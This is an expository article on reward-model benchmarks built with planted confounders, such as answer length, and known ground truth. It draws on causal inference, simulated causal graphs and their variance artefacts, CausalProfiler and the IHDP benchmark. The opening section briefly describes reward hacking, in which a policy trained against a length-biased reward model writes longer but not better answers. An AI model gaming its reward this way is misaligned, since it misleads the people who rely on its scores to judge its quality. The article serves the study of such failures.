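# Building reward-learning benchmarks with known confounders and ground truth

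## Reward models, confounders and ground truth

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer or a behaviour. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The scores then guide the training of a language model. When people make the comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

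Winning answers may be more accurate than losing ones, but they may also be longer, tidier or more flattering to the reader. A reward model that has learned to reward length instead of accuracy can fit the comparisons almost as well, and a language model trained against it will then write longer answers without writing better ones. Researchers call this reward hacking. To test whether a reward model is prone to it, they build benchmarks from data whose true reward they know and deliberately add a confounder, a misleading correlation of known strength. The approach and most of its vocabulary come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions.

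### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂, given a prompt x, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

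A reward model is usually a language model that already handles text well, with a single linear layer added to convert its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*). For each pair in the training set, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.13 if the winner's score is two units higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is two units lower. Gradient descent lowers the total loss across pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this formulation dominant in current practice, although *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards generative reward models, which write out their reasoning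 or a critique as part of the judgement.

Because only differences in reward enter the formula, adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models. Each model may have a different offset for each prompt, so the median of their raw scores is meaningless until the offsets are fixed. For the same reason, a benchmark with a known true reward can compare differences and rankings within a prompt, but not raw scores.

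### What accuracy leaves open

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs from the same source in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple reason to distrust this measure. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a program that counts tokens and picks the longer answer is 80% accurate. Such a program is a trivial baseline. It uses only an artefact of the data and shows what accuracy is possible without judging quality.

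Reward models with equal accuracy can also disagree widely. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must have been between outputs of nearly equal merit, but not all were harmless, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen outputs markedly lower than the model that had chosen them did.

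In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong. Without a reward model, their language model averaged 64.4% over four test sets. When a small reward model chose the best of 16 attempted solutions, the average rose to 66.5%. When they deleted the question from the reward model's input, the average was still 66.1%. Accuracy may have held up because a worked solution often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to follow it alone, and putting random numbers into the question did change the scores a good deal. Still, the accuracy of the selection is almost no evidence of whether the reward model compared the solution with the question.

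### Potential outcomes

Causal inference has precise terms for the difference between predicting an outcome well and knowing what affects it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) introduces them with the example of a job-training programme. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), their employment if they take part, and Y(0), their employment if they do not. The programme's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either takes part or does not, so researchers estimate average effects instead. Simply comparing participants with non-participants gives a biased estimate, because motivated people are more likely to enrol and would be more likely to find work even without the programme.

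Two assumptions rescue the comparison. Ignorability holds that among people with the same measured characteristics W (education, say, and motivation), enrolment is independent of the potential outcomes, as if a coin had decided it. Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, holds that people with every value of W have some chance of enrolling and some chance of staying out. Given both, together with the bookkeeping assumptions that the treatment is well defined and that one person's training does not affect another's outcome, the average effect equals

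the average over W of [E(Y | enrolled, W) − E(Y | not enrolled, W)].

Everything in that expression is observable, so the effect is identifiable, meaning that the assumptions and enough data determine it uniquely. If an effect is not identifiable, no amount of data will determine it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply this to reward models in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The unit is the labeller, the treatment is the prompt and the two answers, and the outcome is the label. Each labeller has a potential label for every prompt and pair of answers they might have seen, and the dataset records the one for the prompt and pair they did see. Ignorability means that the texts a labeller received are independent of the preferences they would have expressed about any texts. Overlap means that every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of coming up. If both hold, the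 share of labellers who preferred y₁ in the data equals the share who would have preferred it had everyone seen that pair. Applying the inverse of σ to this share gives the difference in reward, which is all that one can recover, for the reason already given.

Overlap cannot hold literally here, since no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a condition on features. If the reward depends on a text only through a limited list of properties, such as correctness, tone and completeness, it is enough for every combination of those properties to appear in the data. Even this condition is hard to meet, because complete answers tend to be long. Answers that are both complete and succinct are therefore rare, and few pairs can separate the value of completeness from the value of brevity.

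Thin overlap of this kind makes estimates poor. When there is no overlap, identifiability is lost, as Liu and colleagues prove with a short example. They compare two hypotheses, one in which an artefact such as length influences the label and one in which it does not. If the artefact and the real quality correlate perfectly, both hypotheses give every label the same probability, so training cannot distinguish them. Correlations also do not show which way an influence runs. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that reversing the arrow between a cause and its supposed confounder can leave all the correlations unchanged. For reward models, this means that "longer answers are better because the extra words explain more" and "careful writers happen to write more" can produce the same correlations. A benchmark builder knows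 which is true only because the builder wrote the data-generating process, the full set of equations and random draws that produce the data.

### Confounders and spurious features

A confounder here is a common cause of both the responses being compared and the judgement of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a medical expert who uses a chatbot. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw long answers full of jargon, and experts also like such answers. The user's expertise therefore affects both the prompt and the preference. A reward model trained on these data may learn to reward jargon in answers to niche questions, even when the user is not an expert.

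Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, had already described the same mechanism for choices in general, using a small example. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose the dog three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Cat people mostly see a menu of cat and dog, and dog people mostly see a menu of cat, dog and fish. In the pooled data, people choose the dog 50% of the time from the short menu and 70% of the time from the long one, as though the fish made dogs more attractive. If menus were assigned at random, the figure would be 62.5% for both. On new data collected in the same way, a model that learns the false fish effect predicts better than one that doesn't.

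In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) propose that a confounder is a variable, fixed before the exposure, that belongs to some minimal set of variables that removes all confounding when adjusted for. The older definition, a variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome, is too loose because, as they note, adjusting for some such variables creates bias instead of removing it.

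A spurious feature correlates with the true reward in the data but has no effect on it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the idea with tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both follow the phase of the moon. For reward models, the standard example of a spurious feature is response length. Strictly, the confounder is whatever affects both length and quality, though many papers loosely call length itself a confounder.

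The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes the expert problem, because labellers' expertise no longer affects which questions they judge. It doesn't remove the length problem, because length and quality are correlated in the texts themselves, whoever reads them. Breaking that correlation requires changing the texts, or choosing them so that long poor answers and short good ones are both common.

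Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so length can legitimately affect quality, and by different amounts for different prompts. A benchmark that counts any effect of length on reward as an error assumes that length is always spurious, which is an open question for real data.

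### Where the ground truth comes from

Ground truth is the quantity that a method should recover, and its source determines what a good score means. The most complete kind is a reward that the builder sets by formula. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compute it as a weighted sum of two quality ratings in their preference datasets with tunable correlation. These datasets are semi-synthetic, meaning that the texts are real and the labels are simulated. A formula gives the true reward of any answer whose ratings are known, and it lets the builder define which features are spurious, but there is no guarantee that people's preferences resemble it. A common substitute is a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the human judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used one but warned that its errors might correlate with those of smaller models trained on the same data.

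Using questions with checkable answers avoids both problems within a narrow field. Xu and colleagues define the true reward of a mathematical solution as the probability that it is correct, and comparing the solution with the known result shows whether it is. But people want more from an answer than correctness, and in open-ended conversation there may be nothing to check.

A randomised experiment measures real judgements without confounding, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and answers across a representative population the gold standard. It yields averages over people, not the reward that one person attaches to one answer. It also measures what raters prefer, including their biases. Suppose raters favour a padded answer over a concise one with the same content. An experiment that randomised padding would correctly show that length affects the label, but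 under a benchmark whose formula gives length no weight, a reward model that favoured the longer answer would be making a mistake. Both standards are legitimate, but a reward model cannot satisfy both, so a benchmark's builder has to decide whether the target is the raters' verdict or the quality that the verdict imperfectly tracks.

### A worked example

Simple algebra shows when a spurious feature does damage. Let U be the effort behind an answer, and let U, a, b, d and e be independent random variables with mean zero and variance 1. Quality is C = U + a and length is L = U + b, so effort raises both, and their correlation is 0.5. The preference score is Y = 2C + e, which does not include length.

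Suppose first that the learner observes quality exactly. A regression of Y on C and L then gives C a weight of 2 and L a weight of 0. The correlation between quality and length doesn't distort these weights, because the regression in effect compares answers of equal quality, and among those the longer ones do no better.

Now suppose that the learner has only a noisy proxy for quality, P = C + d. The variances of P and L are 3 and 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with Y are 4 and 2. The least-squares weights therefore solve

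3w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2,

which gives w₁ = 1.2 on the proxy and w₂ = 0.4 on length. Among answers with the same proxy value, the longer ones had more effort behind them on average and really are better than the proxy indicates. As a prediction the weight of 0.4 is correct. As an effect it is false: padding an answer by one unit raises its predicted score by 0.4 and its true score by nothing.

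The effect is visible in the mean squared errors of the three fitted rules. In the middle column length is unrelated to effort, and in the last column effort makes answers shorter, so that L = −U + b. Both kinds of test set are reversed tests, in which the builder removes or reverses the correlation planted in the training data.

| Rule learned in training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation turned round |
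|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × quality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 × proxy | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 1.2 × proxy + 0.4 × length | 3.40 | 4.04 | 4.68 |

The rule that uses length predicts better than the rule that ignores it on data like the training data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a general trade-off like this in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, where learning a spurious correlation can lower the error on data from the same distribution. The flawed rule therefore scores better in ordinary held-out testing, and its flaw shows up only in the reversed test.

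The example also applies to pairs, provided that U differs between the two answers. If U belonged to the prompt and raised the quality and length of both answers equally, it would cancel in the subtraction and length would get no weight. The example also shows that a sound reward model need not be independent of length. Yang and colleagues write their requirement as statistical independence between the reward and non-causal features such as length, and explain it as insensitivity to them. In the example, the true reward, 2C, is insensitive to length but not independent of it, since the two have a correlation of 0.5. A benchmark that penalized any correlation with length would therefore penalize a reward model that matched the true reward exactly.

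In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) runs a similar simulation, with a hidden "engagement" variable in place of effort, and finds a weight on length of about 0.53, though the exact figure depends on the variances. Fokoué's remedy is to remove the influence of length from both the proxy and the preference before fitting the reward, which works if one already knows that length is the feature to remove.

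More data would not help with the noisy proxy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths over 120 days, with hot weather causing both. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the association. Adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt left a statistically significant association in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. The rate of such false findings rises with sample size, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the leftover association.

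Thin overlap instead makes the estimated weight on length imprecise. Suppose the learner again observes quality exactly, but the variances of a and b shrink to 0.01, so that quality and length have a correlation of 0.99. The correct weight on length is still zero, but the standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 with 100 answers, compared with 0.08 before. With 10,000 answers it falls to 0.07. A correlation between quality and length therefore misleads when it is combined with a poorly measured cause, thin overlap or too little data. A larger sample fixes the last two problems but not the first.

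A model trained on too little data can rely on a shortcut, a feature that merely correlates with the label, even when another feature determines the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature determined the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were noise. They used the logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry reward models also use. The model classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of test examples when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The perfect feature alone would have classified them all correctly. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards the solution that separates the classes with the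 smallest weights. The shortcut needed only a small weight because of its large scale, and the model could use the noise features to fit the 100 or so training examples that contradicted it. Their proof requires a strong, large-scale shortcut and many noise features relative to the number of contradicting examples, so that number matters as well as the strength of the correlation.

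## Fully simulated data and the clues it gives away

The worked example of effort, quality and length is a small structural causal model. It has a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop, and an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a random noise term. Causal discovery is the task of recovering the graph from data. Researchers in this field rarely know the true graph behind a real dataset, so they test their algorithms mostly on randomly drawn models. For years these tests contained clues that made the task much easier than it looked, and each attempt to remove the clues left others behind.

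### Sampling a structural causal model

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, describe the usual recipe for linear models:

1. Draw a random graph. One common method gives every possible link the same probability, and another produces a few heavily connected hubs. Putting the variables in a random order and pointing each link from the earlier variable to the later one rules out loops.
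2. Draw a standard deviation for each variable's noise, for example between 0.5 and 2.
3. Draw a weight for each arrow independently, often with a size between 0.5 and 2 and a random sign.
4. Draw the noise and compute the variables in causal order, each as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise.

The builder then knows everything that a method might have to recover. The first step specified the graph. To find the effect of an intervention, the builder replaces one equation with a fixed value and runs the simulation again. The builder can even compute all of a single unit's potential outcomes, which no real dataset contains, by keeping that unit's noise and changing only the treatment.

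### Variance reveals the causal order

Take a chain of three variables whose noise terms are independent and have variance 1:

x₁ = e₁, x₂ = 1.5x₁ + e₂, x₃ = 1.5x₂ + e₃.

The variance of x₂ is 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and the variance of x₃ is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.31. Each variable's variance is 2.25 times that of its cause, plus 1 from its own noise, so sorting the variables from smallest variance to largest recovers the causal order. The same is true of the effort example, where effort has a variance of 1, quality and length have 2, and the preference score has 9.

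Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this happens in most of the simulations their field relied on. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.) They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, while 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the order. Across twelve combinations of graph type and noise, with ten 50-variable graphs for each, mean varsortability ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. In non-linear simulations, the means ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

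The standard choice of weights explains much of this. If a weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, the effect varies more than its cause, provided that no other path connects them. Two thirds of weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2 are that large. Noise also adds to the effect's variance, so when the cause has no causes of its own, the probability that the effect varies more than the cause exceeds 93%. Variance also accumulates along longer paths.

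To find out how much this mattered, Reisach and colleagues wrote a trivial baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on all the variables before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients become the arrows in its graph. On the raw simulated data, the baseline matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known algorithms that search for the graph by continuous optimisation. It also did at least as well as the older algorithms PC, which tests for conditional independence, and FGES, which searches greedily for the best-scoring graph. The researchers then standardised the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances became far less accurate, and sortnregress did no better than the same regressions with the variables in a random order. A version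 of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances had done poorly on the raw data but improved after standardisation.

There was a theoretical reason to doubt the earlier scores. When the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian with unknown, unequal variances, observational data identify the graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. For example, the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃ and its reverse are in the same class. An algorithm that reliably gets the arrows right in this setting must be using some other information.

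NOTEARS gets that information through its objective, the total squared error of predicting each variable from its supposed causes. With only x₁ and x₂, the true arrow leaves an error of 1 for each variable, for a total of 2. The reversed arrow leaves 3.25 for x₂, which now has no cause, and 0.31 for x₁, for a total of 3.56. Once both variables have a variance of 1, the total is 1.31 in either direction, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

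Variance might be a legitimate clue if real causes also varied less than their effects. But the variance of a measurement depends on its unit, which is arbitrary, and a cause can vary more than its effect even when both are measured in the same unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the second may well vary less than the first. On a real dataset of protein signalling, with 11 variables and a graph based on expert consensus, they measured a varsortability of 0.57. Most algorithms did about as well on this dataset as random ordering or a graph with no arrows. One dataset cannot establish what is typical, but this one does not support the near-perfect values in the simulations.

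### What rescaling leaves behind

Many researchers adopted the obvious fix of standardising the data, which equalises the variances but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.83 between x₁ and x₂ and 0.94 between x₂ and x₃, because noise of the same size matters less as the variances grow along the chain. Reisach and colleagues had already noticed this in 2021 and tried a simple rule of guessing that the arrows point in the direction of increasing correlation. On standardised data, the rule gave the right direction for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains, compared with 50% for random guessing.

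In their 2023 paper, Reisach and colleagues generalised the clue to other graphs. A variable's R² is the share of its variance that a regression on all the other variables explains, and it doesn't depend on units. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance. Ideally, one would sort by the share that a variable's direct causes explain, which in the chain is 0 for x₁, 0.69 for x₂ and 0.88 for x₃. Computing that share requires the graph, so R² is used instead. The R² values are 0.69, 0.91 and 0.88, with the middle variable highest because it has neighbours on both sides. Sorting by R² therefore puts two of the three cause-and-effect pairs in the right order, which gives the chain an R²-sortability of 0.67. In random graphs, R²-sortability tends to rise with the number of variables.

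A second baseline, R²-SortnRegress, sorts the variables by R² and then runs the same regressions as before. The researchers compared it with PC and FGES on 1,000 standardised 20-variable models. On graphs with evenly scattered links, the baseline beat PC and matched or beat FGES when R²-sortability was close to 1. On graphs with hubs, it beat both algorithms at all but the lowest R²-sortability values. PC and FGES had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers filled in the correct direction for any link the algorithms left undirected.

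Rescaling makes the data less realistic in another way. If the chain continues to a tenth variable with the same weights, that variable has a variance of about 2,659, of which only 1 comes from its own noise. After standardisation it is almost an exact copy of the ninth variable. Reisach and colleagues prove that R² approaches 1 as the chain gets longer whenever the average logarithm of the absolute weight is positive, as it is for weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2. Smaller weights avoid this but make the influence of distant causes too faint to detect.

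R²-sortability is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than varsortability. It was 0.82 on the protein data, although the baseline gained little from it. The baseline's graph gave the wrong interventional distribution for an average of 48.1 pairs of variables, compared with 43.7 for PC, 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows.

### Standardising inside the simulation

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) introduces internally standardised models, which rescale each variable to a variance of 1 during the simulation, before using it to compute the next. In the chain, x₂ still starts with a variance of 3.25, but it is rescaled to 1 before it enters the equation for x₃, so x₃ also initially has a variance of 3.25. Both correlations are now 0.83, however long the chain becomes, and they no longer indicate which end came first.

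The researchers prove a more general result for graphs that contain no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. With Gaussian noise of equal variance, every graph in the Markov equivalence class can produce exactly the same data with the same weights on the same links, so knowing how the builder chose the weights does not help distinguish these graphs. With ordinary standardisation, by contrast, if all the weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, the correlations reveal the direction of all but at most one link in each connected group of links that conditional independence leaves undirected.

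On commonly used graphs, internal standardisation brought R²-sortability close to 0.5, and the R² baseline lost its advantage. AVICI, a neural network that predicts graphs after training on simulated examples, also lost its advantage. It scored higher on ordinary standardised data, the kind it had trained on, than on internally standardised data. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the simulator's artefacts. A reward model trained on simulated preferences could also learn artefacts of its simulator.

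The clues had not helped every algorithm. PC and GES, another greedy search algorithm, did better on the internally standardised data, especially in large systems, where ordinary standardisation had produced nearly deterministic relationships. NOTEARS also did better than after ordinary standardisation. Further tests suggested that losing the variance clue only partly explained its earlier collapse. Ordinary standardisation also makes the noise levels very unequal, which violates the algorithm's assumptions. An artefact can therefore raise or lower an algorithm's ranking, and a drop in score after removing it doesn't by itself show that the algorithm had been exploiting it.

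### Deciding what to sample

Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, object that simulation designs have too many adjustable settings and no common standard, so developers can pick the settings that suit their own algorithm. Their alternative, the DAG-adaptation of the Onion method, draws uniformly from all the correlation matrices compatible with a given graph. Once the graph is fixed, there are no settings to tune. They acknowledge that the resulting data do not resemble brain scans, climate records or health records.

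In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) measured the clues that remained after each repair, including two older repairs. One rescales each variable as though its causes were independent of one another, and the other makes noise account for exactly half of each variable's variance.

| Sampling method | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|
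| Standard weights, unit noise | strong | strong |
| Rescaling as if causes were independent | reversed on average | reversed on average |
| Half of the variance is noise | none | strongly reversed |
| Internal standardisation | none | slight on sparse graphs, reversed on dense ones |
| Onion method | strongly reversed | mild on sparse graphs, reversed on dense ones |
| Herman and colleagues' method | none on average | mildly reversed |

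"Reversed" means that the quantity tends to fall along the causal order, which is just as useful as a rise to an algorithm designed to detect it. The entry for the Onion method's varsortability conflicts with Andrews and Kummerfeld, who say that varsortability is impossible in their design because a correlation matrix gives every variable the same variance. If both are right, the reversal must arise when the matrix is turned into data.

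Herman and colleagues argue that builders should first decide which patterns real systems would show, rather than remove artefacts one at a time. In a chain X → Y → Z with weights and noise variances of 1, the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. A scientist who leaves X out of the model still finds a variance of 2 for Y, although Y now has no modelled cause. A variable's number of ancestors depends on where the scientist chose to begin the model, so a realistic simulation should not tie variance to that number.

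They derive three requirements from arguments like this. Every variable should have the same variance. The distribution of the weights and noise in an equation should depend only on how many direct causes the variable has, apart from an overall scaling. And a cause's contribution should be able to take any size relative to the noise. Their method draws the weights of a variable with d causes as a random point inside a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. It assigns the rest of the variance to noise, then rescales the equation to allow for correlations among the causes.

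In their view, the mildly reversed R²-sortability that remains is to be expected. A variable with many effects is easy to reconstruct because each effect is a separate noisy reading of it, whereas a variable with many causes is harder to predict because its causes carry no information about its own noise. Tuning a simulation until R²-sortability was exactly 0.5 would therefore remove a real feature of causal systems.

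Herman and colleagues' comparison of algorithms supports the case against fixing simulated data one flaw at a time. BOSS, an algorithm that searches through possible orderings of the variables, did notably worse on their data than on internally standardised data, although the two kinds have similar sortability. Internal standardisation, as usually run, keeps the ratio of each weight to the noise between 0.5 and 2, and they suggest that such restrictions affect scores even when no algorithm is designed to exploit them. However, they note that a builder can still adjust the average amount of noise in their own data, and their three requirements don't determine what it should be.

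### The case for synthetic experiments

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that synthetic experiments are necessary for evaluating causal machine learning because only a simulator can supply the true answer to a counterfactual question. A simulator also lets researchers vary one factor, such as the strength of confounding, while holding the others fixed, whereas results on a real dataset are tied to the peculiarities of that dataset. They don't claim that synthetic data are sufficient. They argue that generators that imitate real data should first pass tests on fully synthetic data, because these generators are themselves causal methods and a popular one, RealCause, gave unstable results when they reran it.

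They accept that every design favours some methods and object to bias that nobody has recorded. They therefore ask researchers to disclose five elements of any synthetic experiment:

1. the set of causal models under study, such as all loop-free graphs whose equations are neural networks of a given kind
2. the set of causal questions, including the variables and values they concern
3. the set of training data, including the sample size, whether the data come from observation or intervention, and any deliberate flaws such as measurement error or hidden variables
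4. the algorithm that generates the models, questions and datasets
5. the distribution that this algorithm produces over all of them

Researchers often omit the last two. Varsortability shows why they matter. Researchers reported drawing weights uniformly, but not that effects would therefore nearly always have larger variances than their causes. Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to measure the resulting distribution when no formula for it exists. If a reward-model benchmark reported a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, readers would also need to know how often the generated pairs set a short good answer against a long poor one.

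The same team also wants methods tested outside the conditions under which they should work. Their example is CausalNF, a neural method for answering counterfactual questions, which assumes every equation is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The team first violated this assumption by passing the noise through a sine function or a function made of straight segments. The errors did not increase significantly. They warn against concluding that the assumption is unimportant, since the noise in that model interacted very little with the other variables.

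Their other test used two models that produce identical observational data but different counterfactuals, so no method can tell from the data which model is true. CausalNF consistently learned the same one and made large errors whenever the other was true. A benchmark containing only the model it learned would have made CausalNF look accurate. Likewise, when length and quality correlate perfectly in training, a reward model's good score may reflect a built-in preference that happens to match the benchmark builder's choice.

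### CausalProfiler

*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source benchmark generator based on these principles. The user first defines a Space of Interest, made up of a class of causal models, a class of questions and a class of data. Its settings include the number of variables, graph density, the share of hidden variables, the type of equation and the sample size.

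The software then samples a graph and hides some variables if the user asks. It assigns each variable an equation, which can be linear, a neural network or, for discrete variables, a lookup table that maps causes and noise to outcomes. It generates data by computing the variables in causal order, and picks the treatment, outcome and other variables for each question. To find the true answer, it intervenes in the sampled model and simulates the result. For a counterfactual question, it first infers which noise values are consistent with the observations, then changes the treatment and recomputes the outcome. The true answers are therefore estimates whose precision depends on the number of simulation draws.

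Panayiotou and colleagues prove that if the lookup tables are sufficiently flexible, every dataset within the Space of Interest has a positive probability of appearing. They point out that some models may still be far less likely than others. This matters given the history of varsortability, because a generator can be capable of producing effects that vary less than their causes and still almost never do so. The software therefore also includes tools for measuring properties that the user's settings leave open, such as how close to linear the relationships are.

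The current version generates only observational data and supports three kinds of question: average treatment effects, average effects within subgroups, and counterfactual effects. It produces tables of variables, so a builder using it to test reward models would have to add texts and pairwise comparisons.

### What nobody thought to model

A simulator contains only what its builder knew to include. Poinsot and colleagues take this objection from Gentzel and colleagues, who favour empirical data, and fully concede that synthetic data cannot capture "unknown unknowns". The problem is serious for reward models. A builder who plants a correlation with length can test whether a reward model learns to reward length, but not whether it would pick up a cue in real preference data that nobody has yet described. Adding variables or more complicated equations doesn't help, because the builder chooses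 those too.

They reply that experiments on real data complement synthetic ones but cannot replace them, because real datasets with known causal effects are few and come from a handful of fields. Panayiotou and colleagues likewise present CausalProfiler as a way to study how methods behave under controlled conditions, not to test whether they are ready for use. On this view, a failure in simulation is more informative than a success. A method that fails when the simulation meets all its assumptions has a fault that real data are unlikely to fix, while one that succeeds has been shown to work only for the causes and correlations the builder put in.

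## Real covariates with simulated outcomes

A builder can take the covariates from a real dataset and simulate only the outcomes, or the outcomes and the treatment. This brings in some of the structure that nobody thought to model. Age, income and education correlate as they do in life, and the builder still knows the true effect because they wrote the outcome formula. The semi-synthetic preference datasets of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar have the same design. The weak point is the formula, which is as artificial as in a full simulation. Researchers have found that small choices in it can decide which method performs best.

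### The IHDP benchmark

The most popular benchmark of this kind starts from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of an intervention for premature babies with low birth weight. The statistician Jennifer Hill built it in 2011. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, describe the construction:

1. Keep the trial's real covariates, 25 for each child, and the real record of which children received the intervention.
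2. Remove the treated children whose mothers were not white. This leaves 747 children, of whom 139 had the intervention and 608 did not. The two groups no longer resemble each other, and some untreated children have no treated counterparts.
3. Replace the real outcomes with simulated ones.

Hill wrote several outcome formulas. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the one called setup B, in which the expected outcomes for a child with covariates x are

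without the intervention: μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

with the intervention: μ₁(x) = xβ − ω.

Here β is a list of 25 weights, each of which is 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability, so about ten covariates matter in a typical run. A is a fixed offset. The builder sets ω in each run so that the average effect on the treated children is exactly 4. Because the outcomes depend only on measured covariates and noise, ignorability holds by construction.

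The exponential makes the effects very uneven. If we leave out the offset and write s for the weighted sum xβ, the effect on a child is s − ω − exp(s). Raising s from 0 to 1 lowers the effect by 0.7, while raising it from 3 to 4 lowers it by 33.5. So in a run that draws many large weights, a few children with high values of s have effects far from everyone else's, even though the average effect on the treated children is fixed at 4. The average over all children isn't fixed, and it varies from −0.6 to 12.6 in the 100 runs that Poinsot and colleagues list.

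### A few runs decide the average

Curth and van der Schaar wanted to know why a neural network called TARNet had repeatedly beaten causal forests on IHDP. TARNet estimates the effect indirectly, by predicting both outcomes from a shared summary of the covariates and subtracting one from the other. A causal forest uses many decision trees to estimate the effect directly. The usual score is the root mean squared error of the estimated effects for individual covariate values, averaged over 100 runs of the simulation.

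The researchers first measured how much the true effects varied among the test children within each run. The standard deviation ranged from 0.04 in one run to 51.51 in another. Errors grow with this spread, so a plain average gives almost all the weight to a few extreme runs. Suppose that over 100 runs, one method has an error of 1.0 in the first 99 and 50 in the last, while a second method has errors of 1.2 and 20. The second method has the lower average error, 1.39 against 1.49, even though it did worse in 99 of the 100 runs.

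Similarly, on IHDP the forests did better than the neural networks in runs where the effects varied little, but much worse in runs where they varied a lot. A forest predicts by averaging over similar children, which works badly at the edge of the data, where the exponential is steepest and there are few similar children. Curth and van der Schaar suggest dividing each run's error by the spread of its true effects, or comparing methods run by run.

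They then changed one formula. They left the covariates and the outcome without the intervention as they were, and added μ₀ to the outcome with it:

μ₁*(x) = μ₁(x) + μ₀(x).

Subtracting one outcome from the other now cancels the exponential and leaves a linear effect, xβ − ω. Almost every conclusion about the ranking reversed. The causal forest was best throughout, direct methods beat indirect ones, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests.

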